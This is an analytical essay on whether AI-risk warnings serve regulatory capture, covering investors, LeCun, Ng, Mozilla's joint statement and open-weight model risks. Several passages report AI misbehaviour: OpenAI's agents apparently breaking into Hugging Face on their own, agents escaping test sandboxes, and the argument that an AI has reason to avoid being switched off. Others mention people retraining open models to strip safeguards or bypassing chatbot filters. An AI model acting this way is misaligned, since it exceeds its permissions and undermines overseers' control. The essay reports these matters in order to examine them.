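McCune returned to the bootlegger argument in September 2025. He wrote that advocacy groups took money from philanthropists and from "legacy corporations" that gained from stifling competition, and that the groups relied mainly on fear. He didn't name the corporations. David Sacks, an investor who was then a White House adviser, accused Anthropic by name the following month. McCune wanted the law to regulate how people use AI rather than how they develop it, and to allow innovation until someone shows it to be dangerous. He also said a five-person business shouldn't have to meet standards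 written for trillion-dollar companies. A revenue exemption or a compute threshold can largely satisfy that request.

One of McCune's historical examples weakens his argument. He said a patchwork of early rules slowed American aviation until the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 centralised regulation. But that Act also created the regulator that Stigler cited as keeping new airlines out. A uniform national rule can save start-ups a lot of paperwork and still create the barrier to entry that incumbents want.

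By April 2026, Andreessen's firm had published *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), which said that the licensing proposals and attempts to restrict open models after ChatGPT's release "did not succeed", partly because of worries about competition and research. Andreessen had written in 2023 that the bootleggers win and that this was already happening with AI regulation, but by his firm's account they had so far lost. In July 2026, Sacks and another investor, Brad Gerstner, joined a new dispute over Chinese open-weight models.

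Ramaswamy and Perault still thought the proposals had done harm. They argued that the threat of restrictions had probably discouraged some developers from releasing models openly and so helped China take the lead in open models. The threat could have had this effect even though no restriction passed, and examples of developers who held back a model because of it would support the argument. It did not stop Meta from publishing Llama 2 and then the much larger Llama 3.1 405B while the proposals were under discussion.

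### Khosla's reply

Vinod Khosla, an investor and co-founder of Sun Microsystems, took the other side in March 2024. He defended OpenAI online after Elon Musk sued the company, partly for abandoning openness. Andreessen accused Khosla of "lobbying to ban open source", and Khosla replied by asking whether Andreessen would open-source the Manhattan Project. *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, 2024) describes the exchange.

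Khosla defended closed models because he thought the United States was in an economic and technological war with China that it had to win, and that publishing its best AI would help China. He didn't want to slow the most advanced research, because he considered hostile states a far bigger danger than the technology. The charge in its usual form therefore doesn't describe him, since his argument didn't rely on AI causing a catastrophe.

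Andreessen answered that if AI labs were like the Manhattan Project, they would need strict vetting, constant internal surveillance and armed guards, but he compared their security to Swiss cheese. He assumed, without offering proof, that China was already downloading all of the labs' work every night. He then called the comparison absurd, saying that AI was mathematics and not a weapon.

A company that sincerely believes its model is as dangerous as a bomb should be willing to pay to guard it. Khosla accepted this point and agreed that the government should both provide and require cyber protection for all leading AI systems, which would have put a burden on OpenAI, a company he part-owned. The same requirement would have been much worse for an open-weight developer, because it cannot guard weights that it publishes.

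### What the investors own

Khosla's firm invested $50 million in OpenAI in 2019, the largest cheque he had written in 40 years, according to *If You Want Something, Try To Make It Happen* (Joaquin, 2024). He has also made money from backing GitLab, a company built around open-source software.

Andreessen's interests are more mixed than his rhetoric suggests. Reilly (2024), in *Apocalypse Not*, points out that Andreessen and Khosla were both investors in OpenAI. Andreessen also sat on the board of Meta, the leading American publisher of open-weight models in 2023. That July, he and several colleagues signed in support of Meta's open approach (Meta, 2023). Andreessen Horowitz led an investment in Mistral in December 2023, the month after Mensch signed the firm's letter to Biden. In a submission to the government, *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness*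 (a16z, 2025), the firm described itself as a leading investor in start-ups and open-source AI developers.

Legal barriers protecting OpenAI from competition would thus have raised the value of one of the firm's holdings and hurt many of the others. Outsiders can't work out the net effect without knowing the size of each stake. Most start-ups in a venture portfolio buy or adapt AI models instead of building them, so free models lower their costs. Foundation Capital, another venture firm, made this point in 2026 in *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, and conceded that "everyone in this fight is self-interested".

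Neither Khosla nor Andreessen seems to have changed sides because of his investments. Khosla was still defending the Manhattan Project comparison in December 2024. Andreessen Horowitz has opposed limits on open models since 2023, despite its stake in OpenAI. It has also reissued *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), an episode of The a16z Show about the original essay.

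The firm changed its position on government help. Andreessen wrote in 2023 that start-ups should receive none. In 2026 Ramaswamy and Perault asked for public money for open-source development, government purchasing that could favour it, and a national institute to give start-ups affordable computing power. Unlike the established firms in Stigler's theory, a venture firm has good reason to want subsidies that attract new competitors, because it invests in such companies.

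## What Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng said

Yann LeCun made the charge on X on 29 October 2023, three days before a British government summit on AI safety. The next day, the Australian Financial Review published an interview in which Andrew Ng made the same charge. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta and had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Ng had co-founded the research group Google Brain and taught Sam Altman at Stanford. Both have repeated the charge since, but Ng has become more careful in what he says about motives, while LeCun has become less careful.

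### The statements of October 2023

LeCun's post was a reply to Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, and named three executives: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* lists OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever instead of Amodei, but the post as reproduced by DailyAI names Amodei. NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim* and Tangermann's *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It* quote more of the post. The quotations from Ng's interview come from Business Insider and 80 Level.

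| Who | Statement | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Altman, Hassabis and Amodei are doing "massive corporate lobbying" | Asking |
| LeCun | They are attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry" | Asking, motive |
| LeCun | Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio are "giving ammunition" to people lobbying for a ban on open AI research | Asking |
| LeCun | If "fearmongering campaigns" succeed, "a small number of companies will control AI" | Outcome |
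| LeCun | The doomsday scenarios are "preposterous" | Risk |
| LeCun | Safe, controllable AI is possible, and he has proposed how to build it | Risk |
| LeCun | Calls to regulate AI research imply that researchers are incompetent, reckless, self-destructive or evil | Rhetoric |
| LeCun | Most academics support open AI research | None of the five, though a survey could check it |
| LeCun | Systems that will hold all human knowledge and culture need to be open to everyone's contributions | None of the five; a political value |
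| LeCun | If open-source AI is "regulated out of existence", a few American and Chinese companies will control people's "entire digital diet" | Effect, outcome |
| Ng | Some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" | Motive |
| Ng | That fear is "a weapon for lobbyists" seeking laws that would badly damage open source | Asking, effect |
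| Ng | That AI could make humans extinct is a "bad idea" | Risk |
| Ng | Licensing AI "would crush innovation" | Effect |
| Ng | Any regulation AI needs should be thoughtful | None of the five |

LeCun gave no example of the lobbying, and Ng didn't name any companies. The weakest part of LeCun's post is its claim about a ban, because neither Altman nor Amodei had asked the Senate for one. Bengio came closer to asking for a ban than any other witness, but LeCun accused him only of helping the lobbyists.

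LeCun's post accused the three executives of lobbying, not of faking their fear. He aimed the word "fearmongering" at Tegmark and his allies, who had no models to sell. Within days he made the distinction explicit. He joked that at least one Big Tech company, Meta, was "not lying about AI existential risk", then added that "lying" was a big word that he hadn't used. VentureBeat quotes him as saying that some technology leaders were "genuinely worried". He thought they were wrong, and that a superiority complex led them to trust themselves, but not the public, with AI. Someone who believes that could ask for a licensing regime without a profit motive.

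Ng went further and gave the wish to avoid competition as the reason for the warnings, connecting the two with the word "so" in his sentence about creating fear. Business Insider summarised this as an accusation of lying, although the sentences it quotes from Ng do not contain the word "lying".

### Ng's fuller position

Ng was milder in his newsletter, The Batch. In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* (2023), he wrote that he did not doubt the sincerity of many people who feared extinction. He thought others had money at stake, with individuals earning speaking fees, nonprofits raising funds and legislators attracting campaign contributions. He complained separately that some corporate lobbyists were using the supposed danger to argue for licences. This is a weaker claim than the one he made in the interview, because lobbyists can exploit a fear that somebody else spread.

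Two weeks later, in *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), Ng wrote that open models also faced pressure from some Americans who wanted to keep the technology from hostile countries, whatever they thought about extinction. He also reported that few of the senior US officials he spoke to took extinction seriously, and that they worried about disinformation instead. If so, warnings of extinction would not have helped lobbyists much in Washington, which counts against the account he had given the newspaper. He thought European officials were more receptive. A British study that he cited in March 2026 also found that warnings of extinction persuaded people less than warnings about AI in warfare, job losses or harm to children, according to Blockchain.News' *Andrew Ng Warns of Anti-AI Messaging Tactics* (2026).

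Ng made his most detailed case in late 2023, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. He argued that large companies wanted licences or burdensome reporting rules to "pull up the ladder" behind them. He wanted governments to regulate applications of AI, such as medical devices, and leave the underlying technology alone. He compared AI to electric motors, which can go into a blender or a weapon. He thought regulating AI models by the computing used to train them would miss the point, just as regulating motors by horsepower would.

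A computing threshold like the one in Biden's order does exempt small developers. Ng proposed to spare them differently, by making duties grow with the number of people a service reaches. A company with 100 million users would have to disclose far more than a start-up with 100. His proposal would burden the largest companies most, and it shows that he did not oppose all regulation.

A year later, in *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2024), Ng still wrote that companies training large models had pushed governments to burden their competitors. He added that warnings could benefit companies commercially even without regulation, because investors may conclude that a technology able to destroy the world must be worth a lot. But he conceded that any particular person's motives "are hard to guess", and said he usually preferred to argue about what a policy would do.

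### Their case against extinction

In his Senate statement, Ng estimated the chance that AI would take over and wipe out humanity in the next 100 years. He broke the disaster into steps and multiplied their probabilities:

- A leading AI system picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 1 in 1,000.
- Other leading systems fail to notice and stop it: less than 1 in 100.
- It gains the means to kill everyone, such as control of nuclear weapons: less than 1 in 100.

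The product is 1 in 10 million, or one such extinction per billion years. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and its assumptions debatable, though he believed the risk was vanishingly small. He wanted the government to pay for better estimates.

Multiplying the figures is valid only if each one is the chance of that step given that the earlier steps have happened. The later figures should therefore be higher, because a system able to evade every other AI would probably also be unusually good at getting weapons. If the last two chances were each 1 in 2, the total would be 1 in 4,000, which is 2,500 times higher. The 1 in 1,000 is also doubtful. Ng based it partly on the AI systems of 2023, which he said already knew that people wanted them to obey the law, and then applied it to a century of future systems. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini,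 2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face on their own in July 2026. A break-in is far less serious than extinction, but it casts doubt on the assumption that such systems will obey the law by default.

Ng argued that the laboratory work needed to make a biological weapon would remain difficult whatever advice a model gave. He also expected drug companies to be turning out cheap new cures before a terrorist could design a pathogen, which would serve as a warning. But that warning might come late, because a new drug, unlike a terrorist's pathogen, has to pass years of trials before anyone can sell it.

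LeCun told the Financial Times in October 2023 that intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate, and that if it did, Einstein would have been rich and powerful. His opponents don't generally assume such a desire. They argue that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since both help it succeed. LeCun's answer was to design AI around fixed objectives and guardrails. This may well work, but it was a research programme for a new kind of system, and the leading companies went on building agents out of large language models, so his proposal is little help in judging how safe their products are.

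### The replies

Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the existential threat, and called this a "datapoint that does not fit this conspiracy theory". LeCun answered that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open models. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) quotes both. Hinton's resignation is good evidence that companies did not invent the fear, but it doesn't rebut LeCun's argument. LeCun, like Andreessen in his argument about Baptists and bootleggers, was claiming only that companies exploit the fear.

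Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments and that DeepMind was not seeking regulatory capture. His denial doesn't settle the question, because he was one of those accused. He divided the risks into near-term harms (such as misinformation), misuse by bad actors, and loss of control over very capable systems. He described misuse as a matter of proliferation and of who has access, so his argument for limiting access would still stand if LeCun were right that the idea of extinction is preposterous.

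Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, agreed that Big Tech was using the fear of extinction, which she called a "quasi-religious ideology". But she and others argued that companies gain because the fear distracts people from present harms, such as copyright theft and lost jobs. On this view, the companies are trying to avoid regulation rather than bring it about, as LeCun and Ng believed they were.

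Another objection is that most technology executives play down the risk of extinction. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that ranked it with pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia did not. If frightening legislators were an obvious way to protect a large technology company, more executives would presumably have tried it. LeCun and Ng could answer that only a firm selling frontier models has much to gain. But Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, called for licensing without its chief executive warning of extinction.

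### Private messages about openness and rivals

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made many of the company's internal messages public. Sources, a technology newsletter, reported that the court had unsealed thousands of pages before the trial in April 2026. The messages are the best available evidence on motive, but they mainly cover one company. The case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission, so nobody was searching them for a lobbying strategy.

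*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* begins with a private message from Altman to Musk in May 2015, months before OpenAI existed. Altman wrote that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had concluded that almost certainly no one could. He therefore thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In another exchange that year he mentioned a "regulation letter", apparently a plan to call publicly for AI regulation, according to techyes. These messages are evidence that his fear and his interest in regulation were older than the market they supposedly protect, and that he was thinking about a competitor from the beginning.

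In a 2016 email that Fortune (2024) quotes, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become "less open" as it got closer to building AI. He worried that an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware could use published research to build something unsafe. In the same email he recommended openness for the time being because it helped with recruitment, which was a partly commercial reason. By March 2023 he was giving competition as a more pressing reason for secrecy than safety.

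The most damaging message is one that Altman sent to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, seven months before he asked the Senate for a licensing regime. In the message, which Willison (2026) reproduces, Altman wanted to publish a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before Stability AI, a company known for open models, or anyone else did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models, and that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded".

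The email proves that Altman saw open developers as rivals and wanted to hold them back, which is a large part of the motive claim. But he planned to compete with them by giving a model away, and he did not mention regulation or danger. OpenAI didn't publish such a model until 2025, when it released gpt-oss. The email is also consistent with his Senate testimony, in which he proposed to leave models of that size alone. It does not connect his wish to hold back rivals with the warnings or the licence, as a document would have to do to prove the charge.

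Stability AI also complicates the claim, because its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, warned about AI risk while selling open models. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful systems. A cynic would add that, because the pause applied only to systems stronger than GPT-4, it would have delayed OpenAI while Stability AI caught up.

### LeCun's attacks on Amodei

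LeCun's criticism gradually shifted from the industry to Amodei. In a Threads post that The Decoder reported, LeCun, then still at Meta, gave two explanations for why Amodei warned about AI and kept building it: either he was dishonest or corrupt, or he had a "huge superiority complex" and was deluded.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to automate most of an espionage campaign. When Senator Chris Murphy called for urgent regulation in response, LeCun told him he was "being played" by people using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence. The report was poorly suited to that purpose, because the hackers had used a closed model and Anthropic was publicising the misuse of its own product. Because the model was closed, Anthropic could detect the hackers and ban their accounts.

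In the October 2026 interview with Forlini, LeCun said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He had "zero concerns" about that year's break-ins by AI agents, and blamed badly designed "sandboxes", the sealed environments in which companies test them. He said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked. But if leading labs can't build a secure sandbox, as he believes, that is a reason to make them meet a standard before they test more capable agents.

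LeCun again called Amodei "deluded" and said that executives who claimed AI could kill everyone were running "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Seven weeks later, on 22 November, he wrote that Amodei's "spiel since GPT-2" had always been to hype the dangers so that governments would outlaw open models and leave him in control (Faisal, 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI教父"杨立昆怒怼Anthropic CEO阿莫迪* (2026), carries the same accusation.

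Calling a man deluded implies that he believes his warnings, but the November post describes a man who uses them to get something. Someone could believe his warnings and also use them this way, and warnings that are bad marketing to customers might be good lobbying of governments. But LeCun gave no evidence for changing his 2023 view that some of these leaders were genuinely worried.

He also claimed that Amodei left OpenAI because he wouldn't have control there. *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, by 龙, recounts an investigation of the departure by the journalist Kevin Roose, who interviewed more than 150 people for The Atlantic. By Roose's account, Amodei had come to see Altman as a manipulator and disliked the company's commercial turn. In December 2017, Amodei emailed his objections to a plan to auction rights to future AI to governments, warning that it would worsen an arms race and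 might lead to human rights abuses. OpenAI told The Atlantic that it had never considered selling the technology to any country. During negotiations over Microsoft's $1 billion investment, Amodei also fought to keep OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer project and help it instead.

LeCun may be half right, because a dispute over whether to trust a company's leaders is partly a dispute about control. But these were private arguments for limits on Amodei's own employer, which makes them hard to explain as hype aimed at open-source competitors.

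### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive text. Amodei was one of OpenAI's research leaders. The company released larger versions in May and August, and the full model that November.

The warning now looks exaggerated. 观察者网 notes that New Scientist called the fears overblown the day after the announcement. It also cites a Cornell test in which people rated the credibility of the model's writing out of ten. The full model scored 6.91, against 6.72 for the half-sized version OpenAI had published in August. Holding back the full model for three more months therefore protected the public from very little. The gap between the May and August versions was wider, as the May version scored 6.07.

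None of this supports the claim that Amodei was trying to outlaw open models. OpenAI's announcement asked governments to consider monitoring the effects and spread of AI, but it did not ask them to stop anyone publishing a model. OpenAI had no commercial product to protect until the following year. It overestimated the danger and delayed its own release, then changed course as the evidence came in and released the full weights to everyone nine months after the warning.

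More recent events would have made LeCun's case stronger. By July 2026 Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, the three men he had named in 2023, were all calling for regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed that a complex certification process would be much harder for start-ups and open-source developers than for the companies these men lead.

### What LeCun and Ng had at stake

Meta, LeCun's employer in 2023, stood to lose from restrictions on open models. Fortune (2023) wrote that it was probably no coincidence that he shared Meta's position. The Decoder suggested that Meta wanted to make Llama a standard platform and earn money from services built on it. But it also said that LeCun could have worked almost anywhere and may have started Meta's open strategy himself.

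His later career supports that reading. He left Meta and now chairs AMI Labs, a Paris company that builds "world models", systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change, for use in industry (Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'*). The company gains if investors see large language models as a dead end, but it depends much less than Meta did on the freedom to publish them. LeCun's view of open models didn't soften when he moved, and he has also objected to restrictions on closed ones. In June 2026 he condemned a US ban on foreigners using two Anthropic models and compared it to banning the printing press, according to Kitson (2026), in *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*.

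Ng runs AI Fund, which starts and invests in companies that mostly build applications. Requiring model developers to hold a licence could leave these companies with fewer free models to build on. Ng usually discloses his connection to them. He did so when he wrote that pupils taking courses from Kira Learning, one of the fund's companies, had heard that AI might cause extinction and were put off working in the field. In April 2024 he also joined the board of Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. Rules that protected closed labs would have benefited Amazon, but he repeated the charge against such labs that October.

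## Mozilla's joint statement on safety and openness

LeCun and Ng both signed a statement that Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published on 31 October 2023, two days after LeCun's post and one day after Ng's interview appeared. The signatories defended open models and warned against badly chosen regulation. They did not accuse anyone of inventing or exploiting fear, though people often count the statement as part of that accusation. Mozilla came closer to making the accusation in what it published afterwards.

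### The text

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* concedes that openly available models carry risks, because malicious people can abuse them and ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly. But it says the same is true of proprietary technology, and that "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous". It calls the idea that only tight proprietary control can prevent harm to society as a whole "naive at best, dangerous at worst". It also warns that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation can concentrate power and hurt competition and innovation. The signatories want openness to support independent research into risks, help regulators monitor large AI systems, and make it easier for new companies to enter the market.

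The joint statement never mentions extinction and names no company. Of the five claims in the charge, it makes only the ones about effect and outcome, and only conditionally. It leaves out the accusations about lobbying and motive that LeCun and Ng made the same week. Someone could accept all of it and still believe that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were entirely sincere, or that AI might kill everyone.

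Someone could also sign the statement while wanting a few dangerous models to stay closed, because it rejects only the extreme view that proprietary control is the *only* path to safety. Amodei had told the Senate in July that open source was good for most sciences. The signatories also acknowledged that they disagreed about how developers should manage and release open models. This helps explain why so many people signed, but it makes a signature weak evidence of which rules the signer would accept.

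### The signatories

More than 1,500 people signed the statement within a week, according to Mozilla's blog post *A Third Way on AI* (2023), and the total later reached 1,821. Mozilla's page lists the first 82 signatories.

Some signatories had a clear commercial interest in open models. LeCun and Joelle Pineau worked for Meta. Arthur Mensch, Cédric O and Charles Gorintin came from Mistral, and Anjney Midha came from Andreessen Horowitz, which would soon invest in Mistral. Two more worked at Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Eight had ties to Mozilla, which had set up an AI lab to work on open-source models. Mozilla's financial interests are mixed, because its biggest source of revenue is Google, which owns a closed lab (RTTNews, *Mozilla aims to bring openness and user control to the AI era*). Mozilla (2026) has since announced a partnership with Mistral.

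Many of the other signatories had no model to sell. They included the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Two were serving ministers, Audrey Tang of Taiwan and Jean-Noël Barrot of France. France did, however, have a promising AI company, Mistral.

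Commercial interest therefore can't fully explain the support for open models. It can't fully explain the warnings either, since Hinton and Bengio gave them and neither had a closed model to protect. But people without a commercial interest can still be wrong, and many of the statement's signatories were experts in law, journalism or civil rights rather than hacking or engineered pathogens. The signatories also chose to sign, so the list can't be used to infer what most AI researchers thought. It also isn't evidence for LeCun's accusation, since people could sign without endorsing it.

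The signatories disagreed about regulation too. Mensch signed Andreessen Horowitz's letter protesting against President Biden's executive order, while Mozilla welcomed the order as practical and responsible. Eight days after the statement, Mozilla's president, Mark Surman (2023), told senators in *AI Insight Forum* to be sceptical of regulating only the applications of AI, which is what Ng proposed. He reasoned that some faults, such as bias and a tendency to invent facts, arise when a developer trains the model, and that the developer is usually best placed to fix them. He wanted binding rules that also applied to open-source developers.

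Surman also warned that many companies used talk of openness "as a facade" to advance their own interests. He thought the law should distinguish a small non-profit research group from a large technology company that releases open models as part of a business strategy. He did not name a company, but the description fits Meta, which employed two of his fellow signatories.

### Whether openness makes AI safer

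The claim that "public access and scrutiny" make technology safer combines two things. Scrutiny means that outsiders look for faults, but access also helps people who want to exploit those faults or use the technology against others. With ordinary open-source software, the benefits usually outweigh the risks because the people running the software want it fixed. Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* gives an example of this kind, in which open source had helped catch critical bugs in tools for developing AI. Users of such tools can install a corrected version. But someone who uses an AI model to attack other people has no reason to want a safer version and can keep the old one indefinitely.

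Open weights have helped outside researchers find flaws in closed models. Surman told the senators that researchers had used open models to develop a method for getting past the safety filters of popular closed chatbots. Their work alerted the closed labs to a weakness. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this use of open models as a risk, since attackers can also study an open model to find flaws in similar closed ones without anyone watching.

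A more recent example is Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested it both through Moonshot's own service, with the company's filter on, and from the published weights on another firm's computers, with no filter. Customers of a closed lab can't normally run the second test. The comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect, though, because the model reasoned before answering only in the first test.

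Other kinds of scrutiny don't require open weights. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Researchers could put the same questions to a closed model through its maker's service. With open weights, they can also examine or alter the model's internals, and they don't need the maker's permission. They still usually can't see its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked 16 notable open releases and found that none supplied the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

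The clearest evidence of the risks of openness also comes from Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. The testers had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against well-guarded companies.

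Four closed models had already completed the same attack, the best of them more reliably than Kimi K3, so on that comparison publishing Kimi K3 added no new ability. But the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, which the public can't simply do, and a closed lab can ban a customer it catches misusing its model, as Anthropic did with the hackers who used Claude for espionage. Kimi K3's marginal risk therefore came from offering a weaker hacking tool without those obstacles.

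The British institute warned that the growing hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. During that delay, defenders can use the stronger closed models to find and fix weaknesses, but they are getting less time. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) adds that people have retrained numerous open-weight models to perform harmful tasks or disable their safeguards. This shows that people want such models, but it doesn't measure the damage done with them.

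The signatories' claim is too strong as a general rule. It applies best to faults that a model's users want to remove, and worst to deliberate misuse. Thirty economists, including David Autor and the Nobel laureate Claudia Goldin, made a similar distinction in Mozilla's undated *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI*. They called open source "generally a boon" for helping developers and users make their own applications safe. On misuse, they acknowledged a "vigorous debate" about whether wider access creates new risks.

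The economists still expected the benefits to outweigh the harms, and compared open-source AI with encryption. Politicians had feared that encryption would help criminals communicate, but most observers now think the economic benefits of an open internet have been much larger than the harm. This is a reasonable precedent for ordinary crime, but it is less reassuring about AI that could help make a biological weapon, because the harm from one successful attack could outweigh a great deal of economic benefit.

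### What a developer can do before release

A developer can't recall published weights, so most of its precautions have to come before publication. One is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, in the hope that users will find it hard to teach the model that material later. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested models whose data had been filtered from the beginning of training. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with the best defences added after the initial training. The paper suggests that collecting material good enough to undo the filtering might take an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert effort. That would stop a hobbyist, but probably not a government.

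*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) casts doubt on even this much protection. If a developer leaves out a set of documents, the weights contain no information about them, but the model may still have related knowledge and learn the missing part quickly. For example, a model that has never seen an attack program can still know a great deal about programming. The researchers made an unfiltered model look about as resistant as the filtered one by changing its parameterisation, roughly the way its numbers encode its behaviour. They concluded that filtering may contribute little or nothing to resistance. Such experiments require the weights and are an example of the scrutiny that the joint statement praises, but the researchers found that open models may be harder to secure than people had hoped.

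In October 2026, Moonshot filtered cyberattack material out of the training data for a commercial model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before releasing the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33 percent. Filtering cancelled about a sixth of the improvement, and the published model was still far better at hacking than Kimi K3. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) put the decision in the context of growing fears about AI-powered cyberattacks.

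Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with additional training. The filter therefore couldn't undo anything Kimi K3 had already learned, whereas the filter in *Deep Ignorance* applied from the start of training. Moonshot also wanted the model to be an excellent programmer, and reported that it scored 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Many programming skills are also useful for hacking, which probably limits what any filter can achieve.

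In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) called Moonshot's account of the filtering frank and unusual for a product launch, but pointed out that nobody outside the company could check the figures until the weights were available. Moonshot still gave up some performance for safety when it could have advertised the higher score. That counts against the assumption that open developers won't take precautions unless the law requires it.

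Moonshot also offered both models through its own service 11 or 12 days before publishing the weights. In July, the British and American testers examined Kimi K3 in that period and published their results four days before the weights were due. Moonshot released the weights anyway. A law could require such a delay, with outside testing, and still leave open models legal. But the tests would only prevent harm if someone could block a release that failed them, and opponents of licensing fear that power over open developers.

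### What the claim about power predicts

The signatories wrote that history shows the wrong kind of regulation can concentrate power, but they gave no examples. The claim is almost impossible to refute because it covers only the "wrong" kind of regulation and what such regulation "can" do. Altman had warned the Senate of much the same danger and could have endorsed the claim himself.

A test requires someone to specify in advance what the wrong kind of rule is. Surman did this in his Senate submission when he predicted that a restrictive licensing regime would make a few dominant companies the gatekeepers of AI. If he is right, open releases and new companies should become rarer after a government introduces such a regime, compared with similar places that have none. Developers might cancel a release or withhold it from one country, and small firms might close or sell themselves to larger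 ones. Concentration that existed before the regime or results from the cost of training would not support the prediction. The prediction can't be tested in the United States, because Congress never adopted the licence.

The signatories also expected openness to help new companies enter the market. Whether it has done so may depend on the measure, since Mozilla estimated in July 2026 that open models accounted for about a third of AI use but only 4 percent of revenue.

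People who worry about concentrated power don't necessarily want lighter regulation. In a joint report, Mozilla and the Open Markets Institute urged governments to use competition policy to stop a few technology giants from dominating AI. In *A Third Way on AI*, Mozilla complained that incumbents had bought or shut down their competitors in the previous decade. Andreessen Horowitz, where a partner had signed Mozilla's joint statement, later objected to regulators who blocked such purchases.

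### Mozilla's later positions

Within a week of the joint statement, Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* made the stronger accusation that some people "use the fear of existential risk" to propose measures that would shut down open-source AI. As an example, it linked to a news report on Altman's Senate testimony. This was unfair to Altman, who had proposed a licence only for the most powerful models. Surman's submission the next day was more careful. He said some parties were pushing for rules that would exempt them or lock in their market position, but described the exclusion of competitors as a possible "byproduct" of regulation.

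In March 2024, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, organised a letter to the US Commerce Department, which was then consulting on open-weight models. The letter, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), doesn't accuse anyone. Its signatories, 23 organisations and 24 academics, asked the government to judge open models by their marginal risk, for example by comparing the disinformation danger of an open image model with that of closed models and Photoshop. They conceded that openness "may exacerbate risks from AI" in some situations. They also wanted agencies for competition, civil rights and science to have a say, as well as those for national security. The department's telecommunications agency used the marginal-risk test in its report that July. Pineau, who had signed the 2023 statement for Meta, signed this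 letter as a McGill University academic, so a list of affiliations doesn't always reveal a signer's interests.

In announcing the letter, however, Mozilla (2024) wrote that leading AI companies had cited fears of misuse to justify secrecy, and that "a clear agenda to stifle competition" lay beneath these arguments. Mozilla made the claim about motive as plainly as Ng had, but it named no company in the passage and gave no evidence of any company's intentions.

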